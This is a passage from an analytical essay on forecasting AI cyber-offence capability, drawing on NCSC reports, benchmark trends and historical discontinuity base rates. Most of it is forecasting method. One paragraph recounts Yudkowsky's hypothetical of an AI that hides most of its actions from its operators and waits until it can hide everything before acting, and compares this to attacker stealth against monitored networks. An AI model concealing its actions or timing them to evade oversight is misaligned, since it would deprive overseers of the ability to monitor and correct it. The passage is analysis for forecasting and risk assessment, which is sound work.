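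Martin reported that by late September attacks had not risen to match the surge in patches. Experts still had not seen such a rise in early November, when the NCSC released its annual review, but Richard Horne warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months.

Three weeks later, the agency reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, attributes the rise to software intended for authorised security testing that lets AI agents carry out much of an attack. Attackers combined it with cheap open models, or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers. One such tool was reportedly used in an attack that compromised the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

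The November reports are compatible because AI-assisted attacks can become more common while the total number of attacks stays about the same, if existing attackers are replacing older tools. Victims may also report incidents weeks after they happen. Martin gives no figures for the size of the rise, so the rise is hard to compare with any benchmark.

The timing gives only weak support for treating the autumn attacks as a delayed effect of April's jump in capability. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model that AISI had tested by July, performed about as well as closed models from February 2026 on short tasks and from November 2025 on cyber ranges. Attackers who used open models of that standard therefore had abilities from before the jump. Those who bought access to closed models may have had newer abilities, but the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reports that none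 of the weaknesses involved was new and that the tools gave attackers nothing they could not typically have obtained before.

The agents let attackers get more work done because they were faster than people, searched exhaustively, learned from their failures and were cheap to run in large numbers. A benchmark of difficult exploits would have predicted this change poorly. The cost of finding and using an ordinary, well-known weakness would have been a better measure, but none of the main benchmarks tracks it.

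The NCSC's response to Zero Energy in December went further than the attack record. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the agency as calling the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". The agency cautioned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of recognised security standards. Such attacks would probably be detectable, but defenders would still need to respond in time.

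The agency also said that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were now likely to be out of date, and asked organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours. This is a sensible use of a benchmark, because the test result made successful attacks on weaker networks much more plausible, and preparing for them is worthwhile even if their number remains very uncertain. However, the NCSC's judgement is not a measurement of attacks that had already taken place.

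### Why attacks can lag behind scores or overtake them

Differences between targets tend to smooth out the effect of a jump. Suppose 1,000 companies have networks that would take an expert between 1 and 256 hours to break into, with 125 companies in each of the eight doublings in that range. Quadrupling a model's time horizon would let it break into at most 250 more of them (own arithmetic). If all 1,000 ran the same software with the same hard-to-find flaw, the first model able to exploit it could break into them all. A jump in ability is therefore most dangerous when many organisations depend on the same product.

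Detection can also create a threshold, because an attack must succeed before defenders stop it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both had perfect scores in AISI's tests on Zero Energy, which had no human defenders, but the median successful run took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. A security team that noticed every intrusion and shut it down after 24 hours would stop more than half of the older model's successful runs and fewer than half of the newer model's.

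Attackers' current tools are noisy and easy to spot, which helps defenders. The NCSC warns that this may change if future tools prioritize stealth. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was barely better than its predecessor at evasion, which suggests that stealth is a bottleneck. If a later model improved sharply at evasion alone, attacks that its other skills already made possible could suddenly start to succeed on networks with active defenders.

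Officials at the NCSC describe the balance between attack and defence in two ways that seem to conflict. In its annual review, the NCSC expects defenders to keep the "structural advantage" because they control the systems under attack and can change and monitor them. Dave Chismon argues that attackers can use AI more freely. Martin's explanation is that an exploit either works or it doesn't, which gives an automated tool a clear signal, while defensive work often has no obvious point at which it has succeeded. A defender's mistake can also shut down the system it was meant to protect, so a person has to approve each action.

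Both views can be right at different times. The defenders' advantage depends on investment and on automated defences that are not yet reliable, while attackers can use the tools they have now. This suggests that attacks will increase before defences catch up, but nobody has good evidence about how long that will take. Most benchmarks are little help in estimating it because they measure attack, which has a clear signal of success that makes it easy to score as well as to automate.

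Limiting access to a model delays attacks, but may make them arrive more suddenly once the limits end. While a model is closed, its developer can monitor users, block dangerous requests and withdraw the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards, and nobody can withdraw it. AISI estimated in July that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months. If horizons double every 4.7 months, the best closed model's horizon would be about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open model's (own arithmetic).

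GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026. If open models trail it by the same 4 to 7 months, they would reach the abilities seen on Zero Energy around January to April 2027. The NCSC expects comparable abilities in open models during 2027, which allows for a longer delay. Illegal resellers could give some attackers access sooner. But developers of open models might take unusually long to reproduce such a large improvement, and AISI cautioned in July that its figures could not predict whether they would reproduce even the improvement seen in April.

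Attackers also need a reason to use new AI abilities. According to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but is highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. Even state-linked attackers often get in through known flaws for which a patch has long existed. While that works, they gain little from a model that can find unknown flaws, so a jump in that ability may have no visible effect. If organisations patched quickly, that ability would become much more valuable to attackers.

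For criminals, falling costs can matter as much as new skills. Suppose breaking into a typical small company is worth $300 to a criminal. Attacking such companies would lose money at GPT-6 Astra's median cost of $429 per successful run, but would make a profit of $132 each time at GPT-6.2 Astra's $168, so they would become worth attacking within eleven weeks. The example is simplified, since the models on Zero Energy started with some access to the network and a criminal has other expenses. Real companies also vary in value, which would spread the change over a longer period.

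The NCSC's own forecasts allow for very different delays. According to Martin, the NCSC warns in its annual review of a rise in incidents within months, but it also expects China and Russia to be routinely using AI in their cyber operations by 2028. It considers an AI-powered ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure highly likely by the same year.

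## Whether technological history is a fair comparison for AI hacking

A forecaster who uses ships, bridges and telegraph cables to predict hacking scores has to accept four claims:

1. Past technologies jumped at a rate that we can estimate.
2. AI hacking ability improves through a process similar to the one that improved those technologies.
3. Scores on cyber tests are comparable to metrics such as tonnage and speed.
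4. The historical rate is therefore a sensible starting estimate for jumps in those scores.

AI Impacts researchers once started from the base rate of large jumps across all technologies, which they then thought was extremely low, and looked for reasons to expect more such jumps in AI in general. None of the reasons convinced them, but they treated the question as open because many people who had thought about it disagreed.

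The claim about past rates is roughly right, but the rate per year and the rate per new record give very different forecasts for AI. People disagree mostly about whether AI is similar enough to the older technologies for the comparison to be fair.

### Can ships tell us anything about software?

Christiano, Ngo and colleagues debated this at length online in 2021. They discussed whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across many fields as people do, would arrive abruptly enough to transform the world or take it over. A jump on a hacking benchmark is a much smaller event, but much of the reasoning also applies to it.

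Rohin Shah thought that if new discoveries rarely had an immediate impact in many different fields, we should suppose that some unknown cause makes sudden impact rare everywhere, and expect that cause to apply to AI too until there is evidence against it. Shah preferred this to assuming that the fields have nothing in common, which would mean that facts about one predict nothing about another. Shah compared this to guessing whether a stranger called Alice has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. We should put the chance below 10% at first, but raise it a lot if we learn that she runs a haunted house every Halloween.

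Rob Bensinger replied that such details can make the base rate irrelevant. A customer in a bookshop shouldn't worry that most shops don't sell books. Similarly, someone in 1800 who learned that a future bomb would use new physics to destroy cities could work out almost nothing about its power from the history of boats and buildings. Shah agreed that new physics would be a good reason to depart from the base rate, but saw nothing like it in AI.

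Richard Ngo pointed out that history can be informative even if the technologies have little in common. We can also learn from it how often people make great leaps of insight and how they tend to misjudge new inventions. This seems right to me for hacking, since people are improving AI models just as they improved ships.

Bensinger's objection still matters because forecasters can measure hacking ability directly. AISI's time horizons and the Cyber-ECI are far better guides to its normal pace of improvement than historical data on technologies such as ships. But these measurements cover only about two years, which is too short to show how often rare jumps happen. The long historical record is most useful for estimating that.

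Holden Karnofsky objected to ignoring base rates altogether. If we give a sudden breakthrough more than a 5% chance because no known fact rules it out, we seem to have to do the same for countless start-ups with plausible plans to revolutionise their industries. The investor Peter Thiel had backed many companies with ambitious plans for physical products, and Karnofsky didn't think any had come close to achieving them.

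In a later comment, Shah accepted Sempere's estimate that about 24% of fields have a big discontinuity at some point, but thought a jump around human-level AI was much less likely. Such a jump would have to be enormous and happen at one particular point on the curve, in a field where people had already worked hard for decades, and nobody could point to a likely cause. Apart from the size requirement, these reasons mostly apply to a forecast about one cyber benchmark in one year. A jump equal to several months of progress is enough to matter to defenders, and jumps of that size should be more common than the kind Shah was discussing.

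Yudkowsky distrusted the way people choose comparisons. Gradualist reasoning seems to imply that Steve Jobs could have found a successor 90% as good, yet by Yudkowsky's account Jobs looked and failed. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, answered that future AI progress is much more like progress in other technologies and on AI benchmarks than like the talents of chief executives. Yudkowsky suspected that this was like claiming that a coin always lands heads on "Heady occasions", when identifying such an occasion involves checking how the coin landed.

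Forecasters of hacking ability are also tempted to choose a comparison group after seeing a result, which lets them defend almost any starting estimate. In AI Impacts' collection, 81% of product features had a jump of ten years or more, compared with 33% of product performance proxies and neither of the two AI trends.

### Image recognition and chess

AlexNet was a neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs label images. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, every team in 2010 and 2011 got at least a quarter of the images wrong, while AlexNet got 16.4% wrong. That put AlexNet 3 years ahead of the trend in the error rate, 4 years ahead of the trend in its logarithm, or 6 years ahead of the trend in its reciprocal.

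The smallest of these figures is easy to reproduce. The best error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, an improvement of 2.4 percentage points in a year, so AlexNet was

(25.8 − 16.4) / 2.4 − 1 = 2.9 years early.

Measured by raw error rate, even a program that labelled every image correctly would have been only 9.75 years early (own arithmetic), so AlexNet could not have produced a ten-year discontinuity.

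The trend is also so short that if the best error rate in 2011 had been 27%, AlexNet would have been almost 8 years ahead of it instead of 3. The faster progress that followed was arguably more important than the jump. The winning error rate fell to 3.6% by 2015, halving about every 16 months, whereas at the pace of 2010 to 2011 it would have taken nearly eight years to halve (own arithmetic). A search for ten-year jumps misses this change in the rate of progress.

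The chess record is much longer. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard hardware. The only notable jump between 1984 and 2018 came in 2008 and equaled four years of progress at the previous rate. That year the association moved some programs to a faster computer with eight times the memory, and a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Other rating lists jumped at about the same time without changing their hardware, so both the software and the computer seem to have contributed. The average program on the Swedish list gained about 120 rating points, enough to score roughly two-thirds of the game points against an opponent at its old rating (own arithmetic).

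A hacking benchmark would show the same kind of jump if its testers raised the token budget just as a better model came out. The chess record also shows that a famous event may not be a discontinuity. IBM's Deep Blue, which ran on hardware IBM had built for it, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but the ratings of programs on ordinary computers roughly continued their earlier trend.

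Two AI trends are very little evidence. If 53% of AI trends had jumps of ten years or more, as in the whole collection, a sample of two would still have a 22% chance of containing none. Finding none in two is compatible with a true share as high as 78% (95% upper limit, own arithmetic). The choice of threshold matters even more. With a threshold of three years instead of ten, chess would count as having jumped. Image recognition would also count on two of its three measures and narrowly miss on the third.

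Go might have been a more informative case, but AI Impacts did not include it among the 38 trends. Yudkowsky considers DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo a clear break in the trend. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky overestimates the size of the jump (Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, another discussion from the same series).

### Does hard work make progress smooth?

Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that somebody usually builds a slightly worse version of a technology first, because it is easier to build. AI developers try to make their systems useful, so usefulness should improve fairly smoothly. Features that nobody is trying to improve can change quickly, as they often have in other technologies.

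Christiano later gave two reasons for expecting this. Valuable inventions generally take a lot of work, and bigger rewards attract more people to do that work. As more people search a field, fewer small ideas with large effects are left to find. He therefore expected progress in machine learning to become less jumpy as the field grew.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse version usually comes first but denies that its effect is nearly as large. An almost-critical nuclear pile preceded the first critical one by only about an hour. Multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 are very close, but over 10,000 generations of neutrons, a chain reaction shrinks about 22,000-fold at the first and grows about 22,000-fold at the second (own arithmetic). Yudkowsky also notes that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and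 a tenth of its transactions.

In an example from Yudkowsky that applies almost directly to hacking, an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would have reason to wait until it could hide everything before acting. An intruder on a monitored network faces a similar threshold. The chance of staying hidden through a 32-step attack compounds over the steps, as the chance of completing it does, so a small gain in stealth at each step could greatly raise the chance of going unnoticed throughout.

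Christiano suggested that the two might not disagree much about ordinary progress, with one calling it "pretty smooth" and the other calling the same curve "pretty lumpy". This is quite plausible for hacking benchmarks, because a seven-month lead on the Cyber-ECI is large for a defender but tiny compared with the historical jumps.

Christiano's argument predicts smooth progress in hacking only if developers are trying hard to improve it, and outsiders don't know how hard they are trying. The April jump fits the argument if developers were working mainly on coding and hacking ability was a by-product. Adding Mythos Preview hardly changed METR's software trend, while the hacking scores rose well above their trend.

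But the jump could also have come from a developer starting to train seriously for security tasks. When people first work hard on a neglected skill, they may make many easy gains at once. In that case, hacking ability would jump when the training began and then improve more smoothly. The rough doubling time of 4 months on CyScenarioBench between April and September is compatible with that, although the estimate uses only ten scenarios.

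An argument that can explain both a jump and its absence risks becoming another "Heady occasion". To avoid this, forecasters would have to say, before seeing the scores, how heavily developers are optimising a skill. Developers could help by publishing how much of each model's training consisted of security tasks.

### Are benchmark scores like other records?

Designers of cyber benchmarks want tasks that current models mostly fail and later models can solve, and testers lose interest once scores approach the maximum. The benchmarks in use at any time are therefore likely to be ones on which scores are about to climb quickly. They should show more apparent jumps than a fixed, lasting metric such as warship tonnage, which nobody chose because it was about to rise steeply.

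New models also arrive in steps. A developer may train a much larger model without releasing anything in between, so an ability that improves gradually with size can go from poor to good in a single release. Ships and bridges came in steps too, but new AI models can replace older ones within a few months, and no shipbuilder replaced most of the world's fleet that quickly.

Chess ratings avoid some of these problems because they have no maximum and old programs can keep playing new ones. Time horizons are the nearest equivalent in hacking, as long as testers keep adding longer tasks. A contest where models attack and defend the same networks could produce a chess-style rating, and would also measure defence, which most cyber benchmarks leave out. For now, historical rates apply better to time horizons and broad indices than to the percentage of tasks solved on one test.

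### Surprise and spending

One commenter on Sempere's survey of technologies thought the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress was nearly useless, because with enough hindsight and variables someone can always find a smooth curve, even for the coronavirus pandemic. The commenter suggested asking instead whether the effects were sudden for other large groups and their decision-making. For example, large ships may have improved gradually in Europe, but the progress would have looked sudden to the Aztecs.

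Sempere replied that the survey had not looked for gradual progress behind apparent jumps. For example, it counted radar as a discontinuity, even though engineers improved it through several versions during the Second World War, because progress was so fast that German submarines became much less effective.

The commenter is right that a smooth trend can still surprise people. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, they grow about 34-fold in two years (own arithmetic). A hospital that plans its security budget two years ahead could be badly unprepared even if no model exceeds the trend. But unlike a true jump, a smooth trend makes a warning possible, so the distinction is still useful to anyone who can pass the warning on in time.

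Another commenter points out that a jump in any strategically important ability is enough, so the rate of jumps on a single benchmark is too low for this purpose. In hacking, the important abilities include stealth and the cost of a successful attack, and neither has a long public record of measurements.

A commenter in the same thread argued for separating jumps in technology from jumps in spending. GPT-3 followed a known relationship between a model's size and its performance, so if it was ahead of its time, it was because OpenAI had spent more than expected. Large jumps in spending are easier to rule out. The commenter estimated that a secret project costing $1 trillion, when ordinary projects cost $100 million, would have been slightly under four years ahead of the existing trend in computing for AI.

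A reply pointed out that several of AI Impacts' historical discontinuities also came from sudden increases in spending. A forecaster who leaves spending out of the AI forecast should therefore leave those cases out of the historical rate too.

For hacking, spending on running models may matter more than spending on training them. Building a much larger model takes time and a lot of hardware, but someone with access to an existing model can make many more attempts almost immediately. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, a hundred successful runs would total $16,800 (own arithmetic). A modest budget could therefore produce a sudden increase in attacks without any jump in technology.

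### Earlier automated hacking and code-breaking

Ships and bridges are distant comparisons for AI hacking. People have been automating parts of hacking for decades, and the tools they built should be a better reference class, but most of those tools don't provide a usable trend.

Fuzzers are programs that feed other programs large amounts of random or altered input until something crashes. In a 1990 study, Barton Miller and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin used this method to crash or hang between a quarter and a third of the Unix programs they tried. Later fuzzers, such as American Fuzzy Lop in 2013, tracked which parts of a program each input reached and used that to choose the next inputs. This was a major improvement, but fuzzers are usually measured by the number of bugs they find. That number also rises with the effort spent looking, as does the number of flaws found with AI.

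Exploit frameworks package working attacks on known flaws so that testers don't have to write their own. The best known, Metasploit, appeared in 2003. It may well have caused a sudden fall in the time a beginner needed to exploit a known flaw, but there is no standard series of such times from before and after its release. That data would have been a useful comparison, because Metasploit made known flaws quicker to exploit, as did the AI tools behind the attacks of autumn 2026.

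DARPA, the American defence research agency, has held two large competitions for systems that find software flaws. In the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in 2016, seven machines found, exploited and patched flaws without human help, in software written for the contest. The winner, Mayhem, then played against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference and came last. The AI Cyber Challenge used real open-source programs with planted flaws. The competing systems found 37% of those flaws in the 2024 semi-final and 77% in the 2025 final.

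That is a large gain, but the two rounds used different tasks and budgets, and two points are too few to establish a trend. The 2016 results can't serve as a third point because that contest used a different kind of software and scored a different task.

Factoring has by far the best data. RSA encryption depends on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors. Its inventors, and later RSA Laboratories, published such numbers as challenges. The table applies AI Impacts' method to some of the records for factoring these numbers, assuming a straight-line trend in the number of digits since 1991 (own arithmetic).

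| Date of record | Digits | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| April 1994 | 129 | 0.2 |
| April 1996 | 130 | −1.9 |
| August 1999 | 155 | 2.4 |
| December 2003 | 174 | 2.1 |
| May 2005 | 200 | 3.0 |
| December 2009 | 232 | −0.1 |
| December 2019 | 240 | −8.8 |
| February 2020 | 250 | 1.8 |

No record was more than about three years early, and one was almost nine years late. Even a better algorithm produced no visible jump. The team that factored the 130-digit number in 1996 used the number field sieve, which needed much less computing than the method used on the 129-digit number two years earlier, but they added only one digit to the record.

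The number of digits also depends on how much computing people are willing to use. The same group of researchers factored the 240-digit and 250-digit numbers within three months of each other, but the first took the equivalent of about 900 years on a single processor core and the second about 2,700.

Factoring is a well-studied problem, and attacks on newer codes have been much more abrupt. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru found an attack that could break SIKE, a proposed encryption method meant to resist quantum computers, in about an hour on one processor core. SIKE's designers had expected an attack to be infeasible. The public record of earlier attacks on SIKE would have given little warning, and AI Impacts' formula can't give the size of the jump without an earlier rate of progress to compare it with.

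The history of code-breaking therefore supports different expectations for different targets. Christiano's argument works well for problems that many experts have attacked for decades with gradually improving results, but a single mathematical idea can break a young cryptographic system all at once. Hacking benchmarks include both kinds of problem, since some tasks need many routine steps and others depend on one hard discovery.

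### How much weight history deserves

The closer comparisons are too few to replace AI Impacts' collection, and the collection is too distant to outweigh direct evidence about AI. One way to combine them is to decide how many AI releases the historical record is worth. Suppose that ten models have set records in hacking ability and that one of them, Mythos Preview, was a jump. History suggests a rate of 1.4% per new record. If it is worth n releases, the combined estimate for the next record is

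(0.014 × n + 1) / (n + 10).

| Weight given to history | Chance that the next record is a jump |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| 10 releases | 5.7% |
| 100 releases | 2.2% |
| 1,000 releases | 1.5% |

These figures are illustrative (own arithmetic), because the number of record-setting models is invented and a lead of seven months is much easier to achieve than a century of progress. Someone who accepts Shah's case for a common cause might give history the weight of a hundred releases, while someone persuaded by Bensinger might give it ten or fewer. A weight of 1,000 is hard to justify, since a clear jump in AI hacking would then barely change our expectations about the next one.

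## Making a forecast and checking it against what happened

A useful forecast of how well the next leading model will do at hacking gives a predicted score, a range around it, and the chance of a jump, meaning a result far above that range. Forecasters can get the score and range from the recent trend, but they have to estimate the chance of a jump by counting past jumps. That estimate can differ threefold depending on how much weight they give to the history of ships and telegraph cables.

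Few people have published checkable forecasts of AI hacking ability. Every such forecast made around the start of 2025 for the Cybench exercises was too low, although no single model clearly showed a sudden jump in ability that year.

### A worked forecast

The numbers in this example are invented, except for AISI's doubling times and the historical rate of 1.4%. Suppose a testing institute has hacking tasks long enough that the best models still fail some of them. It measures each model's time horizon at 80% reliability, with a fixed token budget. The best model now has a horizon of 8 hours, and a forecaster wants to predict the horizon of whichever model is best three months from now. The forecaster decides in advance that a jump means a result at least six months ahead of the trend.

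With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the trend predicts

8 × 2^(3/4.7) = 12.5 hours.

Uncertainty in the doubling time has little effect over three months. A doubling time of 4.1 months gives a forecast of 13.3 hours, and one of 5.0 months gives 12.1 hours. The scatter of individual models around the trend matters more. If one standard deviation is a factor of 1.5, the 90% range is about 6 to 24 hours.

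A model six months ahead of the trend would have a horizon 2.4 times as long as predicted, or about 30 hours. If the scatter around the trend followed a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, this would happen about 1.5% of the time. But a normal distribution fitted to a dozen models gives unreliable estimates for rare events, so the forecaster estimates the chance of a jump separately.

AI Impacts' historical rate is 1.4% per new data point. Suppose that two of the last twelve leading AI releases were jumps by the six-month definition. If the historical record is worth n releases, the chance that the next release is a jump is

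(0.014 × n + 2) / (n + 12).

| Weight given to history | Chance that the next release is a jump | Chance of at least one jump in the next ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 releases | 9.7% | 57% |
| 100 releases | 3.0% | 26% |

The last column allows for uncertainty about the rate. The choice of weight also changes the range for the next model. With a 3% chance of a jump, the top of the 90% range rises only from 24 hours to about 26. With a 10% chance, the top is somewhere above 30 hours, and the forecaster has to estimate how large jumps usually are to give a figure.

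The twelve releases provide some evidence about the right weight. If the true rate were 1.4%, twelve releases would include two or more jumps only about 1% of the time. So either the forecaster has seen something very unlikely, or the historical rate does not apply to these jumps.

The second explanation is more plausible, because the historical rate covers jumps of at least a century of progress, while the forecaster is counting jumps of six months, which should be more common. AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities of ten years or more, about six times as many as the 14 that were both large and robust. Raising the 1.4% in the same proportion gives 8.8% and changes the two estimates in the table to 13% and 10%, so the weight given to history matters much less. This adjustment is crude, since most of the 88 were not robust and ten years is still far more than six months, but using the unadjusted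 1.4% probably makes the forecast too low.

The forecaster also needs to check whether the two jumps were separate events. If two companies released unusually strong models in the same month because both had adopted the same training method, the jumps arguably count as one. That would lower the original estimates from 9.7% to 5.2% and from 3.0% to 2.1%.

### Telling a faster trend from a lucky model

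The worked forecast assumes the doubling time stays constant. AI Impacts' rule of waiting for more fast points is one way to check this. A more formal method is to fit a line with a bend and see whether the slope changes much there.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, did this for general AI ability. It used 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, then fitted two connected straight lines to the leading models' abilities. The lines fit the data best when they met in April 2024. Ability grew by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 afterwards, or 1.95 times as fast.

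The researchers had decided to count an acceleration as detected only if the rate at least doubled, so this one narrowly missed the cut-off. That cut-off is arbitrary, and METR's separate estimates of software time horizons support the result. They suggest that the doubling time fell from about seven months to four in 2024, which is 1.75 times as fast.

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly the method would detect an acceleration by simulating models whose ability suddenly began to grow two, four or eight times as fast. With moderate noise in the scores, the method detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months. Larger accelerations were not much easier to detect. Noise mattered far more, with detection taking about four times as long at four times the baseline noise as at half the baseline.

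The method also raises many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the conditions. If a forecaster initially thinks there is a one in five chance that progress has recently sped up, an alarm raises that chance to only 40%, even if the method always detects a real acceleration (own arithmetic). The researchers recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

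A general index also describes a model's ability with one number, which can hide differences between skills. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. A model that had improved only at hacking might hardly move the index. The Cyber-ECI avoids this problem, but it combines about fifteen benchmarks instead of 38 and has a shorter history, so a change of slope would be harder to detect.

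How researchers divide up the benchmarks can also affect the result. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding information. This is also a concern for the Cyber-ECI, because Epoch AI counts AISI's four levels of capture-the-flag tasks as separate benchmarks, although the levels do differ in difficulty.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves by how well they forecast. They range from a straight line to a hyperbola, which fitted the data on old warships well and then failed. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the scores up to a certain date, used it to predict the scores that followed, and repeated this after adding each later AI model. The main test was the average error over the next six months, so a flexible curve that fits past scores closely can still do poorly.

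Three of the four measures had accelerated: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematical ability. The best forecasts overall came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to the other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast, so the change was both a jump and a faster trend, like the arrival of the 93-kelvin superconductor. Several other accelerating curves forecast almost as well, and Epoch AI could not determine an exact growth rate.

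Epoch AI also checked whether more frequent releases could have made progress look faster. It filled in the days between record-setting models with a straight line, so that months with many releases would not count for more than months with few, and reached the same main conclusions.

The fourth measure came from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks on which models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. It showed no acceleration. This may be because developers have not trained models for such restricted conditions. An acceleration would also be hard to detect because there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

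None of the four measures covers hacking. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration may be limited to skills such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, which lets developers train models automatically. Much of hacking can also be checked this way, since a captured flag is either right or wrong. AISI revised its doubling time for hacking from 8 months to 4.7, which implies growth about 1.7 times as fast (own arithmetic). That is close to the change in METR's software horizons.

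While the pace remains uncertain, a forecaster can give each possible trend a probability instead of choosing one. The difference between trends hardly matters for a model due next month. Over a year, however, a horizon grows about sixfold if it doubles every 4.7 months and sixteenfold if it doubles every 3 months (own arithmetic), so a one-year forecast should have a much wider range.

### Forecasts of hacking scores for 2025

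AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 that asked people to predict the best Cybench score by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the answers with what happened. Most of the 421 respondents expected rapid progress, and half thought machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Even so, their median forecast for Cybench was 62%, while the actual best score was 82%.

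In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues published *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, a forecast based purely on trends. They extrapolated the ratings of leading models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and used an S-shaped curve to convert the ratings into benchmark scores. They made one forecast for models with a simple set of tools and another for the best publicly known setups. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus also made predictions, though only eight people had answered the Cybench question by February.

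| Forecast | Predicted Cybench score | Difference from the actual 82% |
|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, median | 62% | 20 points too low |
| Pimpale and colleagues, simple tools | 55% | 27 points too low |
| Pimpale and colleagues, best setups | 66% | 16 points too low |
| Metaculus, February 2025 | 70% | 12 points too low |

The forecast for simple tools was meant to be conservative, so it should not count as a failed prediction of the best score. The other three forecasts are fairer comparisons, and all were too low.

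The survey's error came partly from a wrong starting figure. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* explains that the organisers told respondents the best score so far was 35%, not knowing that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. On an S-shaped curve like the one behind the Cyber-ECI, going from 35% to 62% takes as much improvement as going from 45% to 71%. If respondents started from the figure they were given and added the progress they expected, the mistake accounts for about 9 of the 20 points of error. Even measured from 45%, the improvement over the year was about one and a half times what they expected (own arithmetic).

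After reading the reasons a few dozen respondents gave, Epoch AI suggested two further causes. Some respondents had a general sense that the benchmark was hard and did not extrapolate its trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores because these would attract scrutiny. The failure to extrapolate can't be the whole explanation, since Pimpale and colleagues did extrapolate trends and came only four points closer. Their method's typical error on older data from other benchmarks was 9.5 percentage points, so its 16-point miss was larger than usual.

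Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too conservative because it left out the recent move to using much more computing power while a model works on an answer, which was part of the shift to reasoning models. Anyone forecasting at the start of 2025 had mostly seen data from before the trend became steeper, so we should expect their extrapolations to be too low.

Both methods overestimated progress in programming, the opposite of their mistake about hacking. The survey's median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, was 88%, and Pimpale and colleagues predicted 87% for the best setups. The actual score was 80.9%, so forecasters were not too cautious about AI in general. A forecaster might therefore raise an estimate for hacking slightly above the trend, but one benchmark in one year is weak evidence for doing so.

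AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the group's staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the survey and did particularly well on Cybench compared with other forecasters. But each did worst on another benchmark, where they had predicted too much progress. Their success on Cybench may therefore reflect high expectations for AI in general as much as any insight into hacking.

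Metaculus later showed an estimate of 82.6% for the same question, almost exactly right. This does not count as a successful year-ahead forecast, because Metaculus users can revise their predictions as new scores come out. Measuring forecasters' skill requires predictions saved at a fixed date.

### Other forecasts, and one that is hard to check

Evidence from related fields is mixed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a panel of experts predicted AI scores on a difficult programming test. The median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of questions, but the questions change over time and later sets may be harder.

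Biology provides a more extreme case. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median respondent thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030. When the researchers ran the test, existing models already matched such a team. Like the AI Digest respondents with Cybench, these respondents misjudged what AI could already do, so checking the latest results may be the easiest way to improve a forecast.

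Forecasters have also overestimated AI progress. On Metaculus, 143 people predicted the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by 30 April 2026. Their combined forecast was 164, and the result was 159. GPT-5 scores about 150 on that scale and the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 130, so the 5-point error was a quarter of the difference between them. That same month, Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend in hacking, which is another reason to forecast hacking separately from general ability.

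Some forecasts about hacking may be unpublished. In a comment on *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the institute had completed private research on AI and cybersecurity risk and would publish some of it soon.

Some published forecasts are hard to check because of the measures they use. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), part of the *AI 2027* scenario, projects Cybench scores for the best model that any company has internally, given up to ten attempts at each task and costing no more than a human would. It also forecasts a "hacking horizon", based on how long tasks would take a team of five top professionals. These measures are sensible for estimating what a company's secret model could do. But outsiders cannot tell whether the projections were right, because they cannot test such models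 and public Cybench scores usually come from different conditions.

### Warnings from people with access to the models

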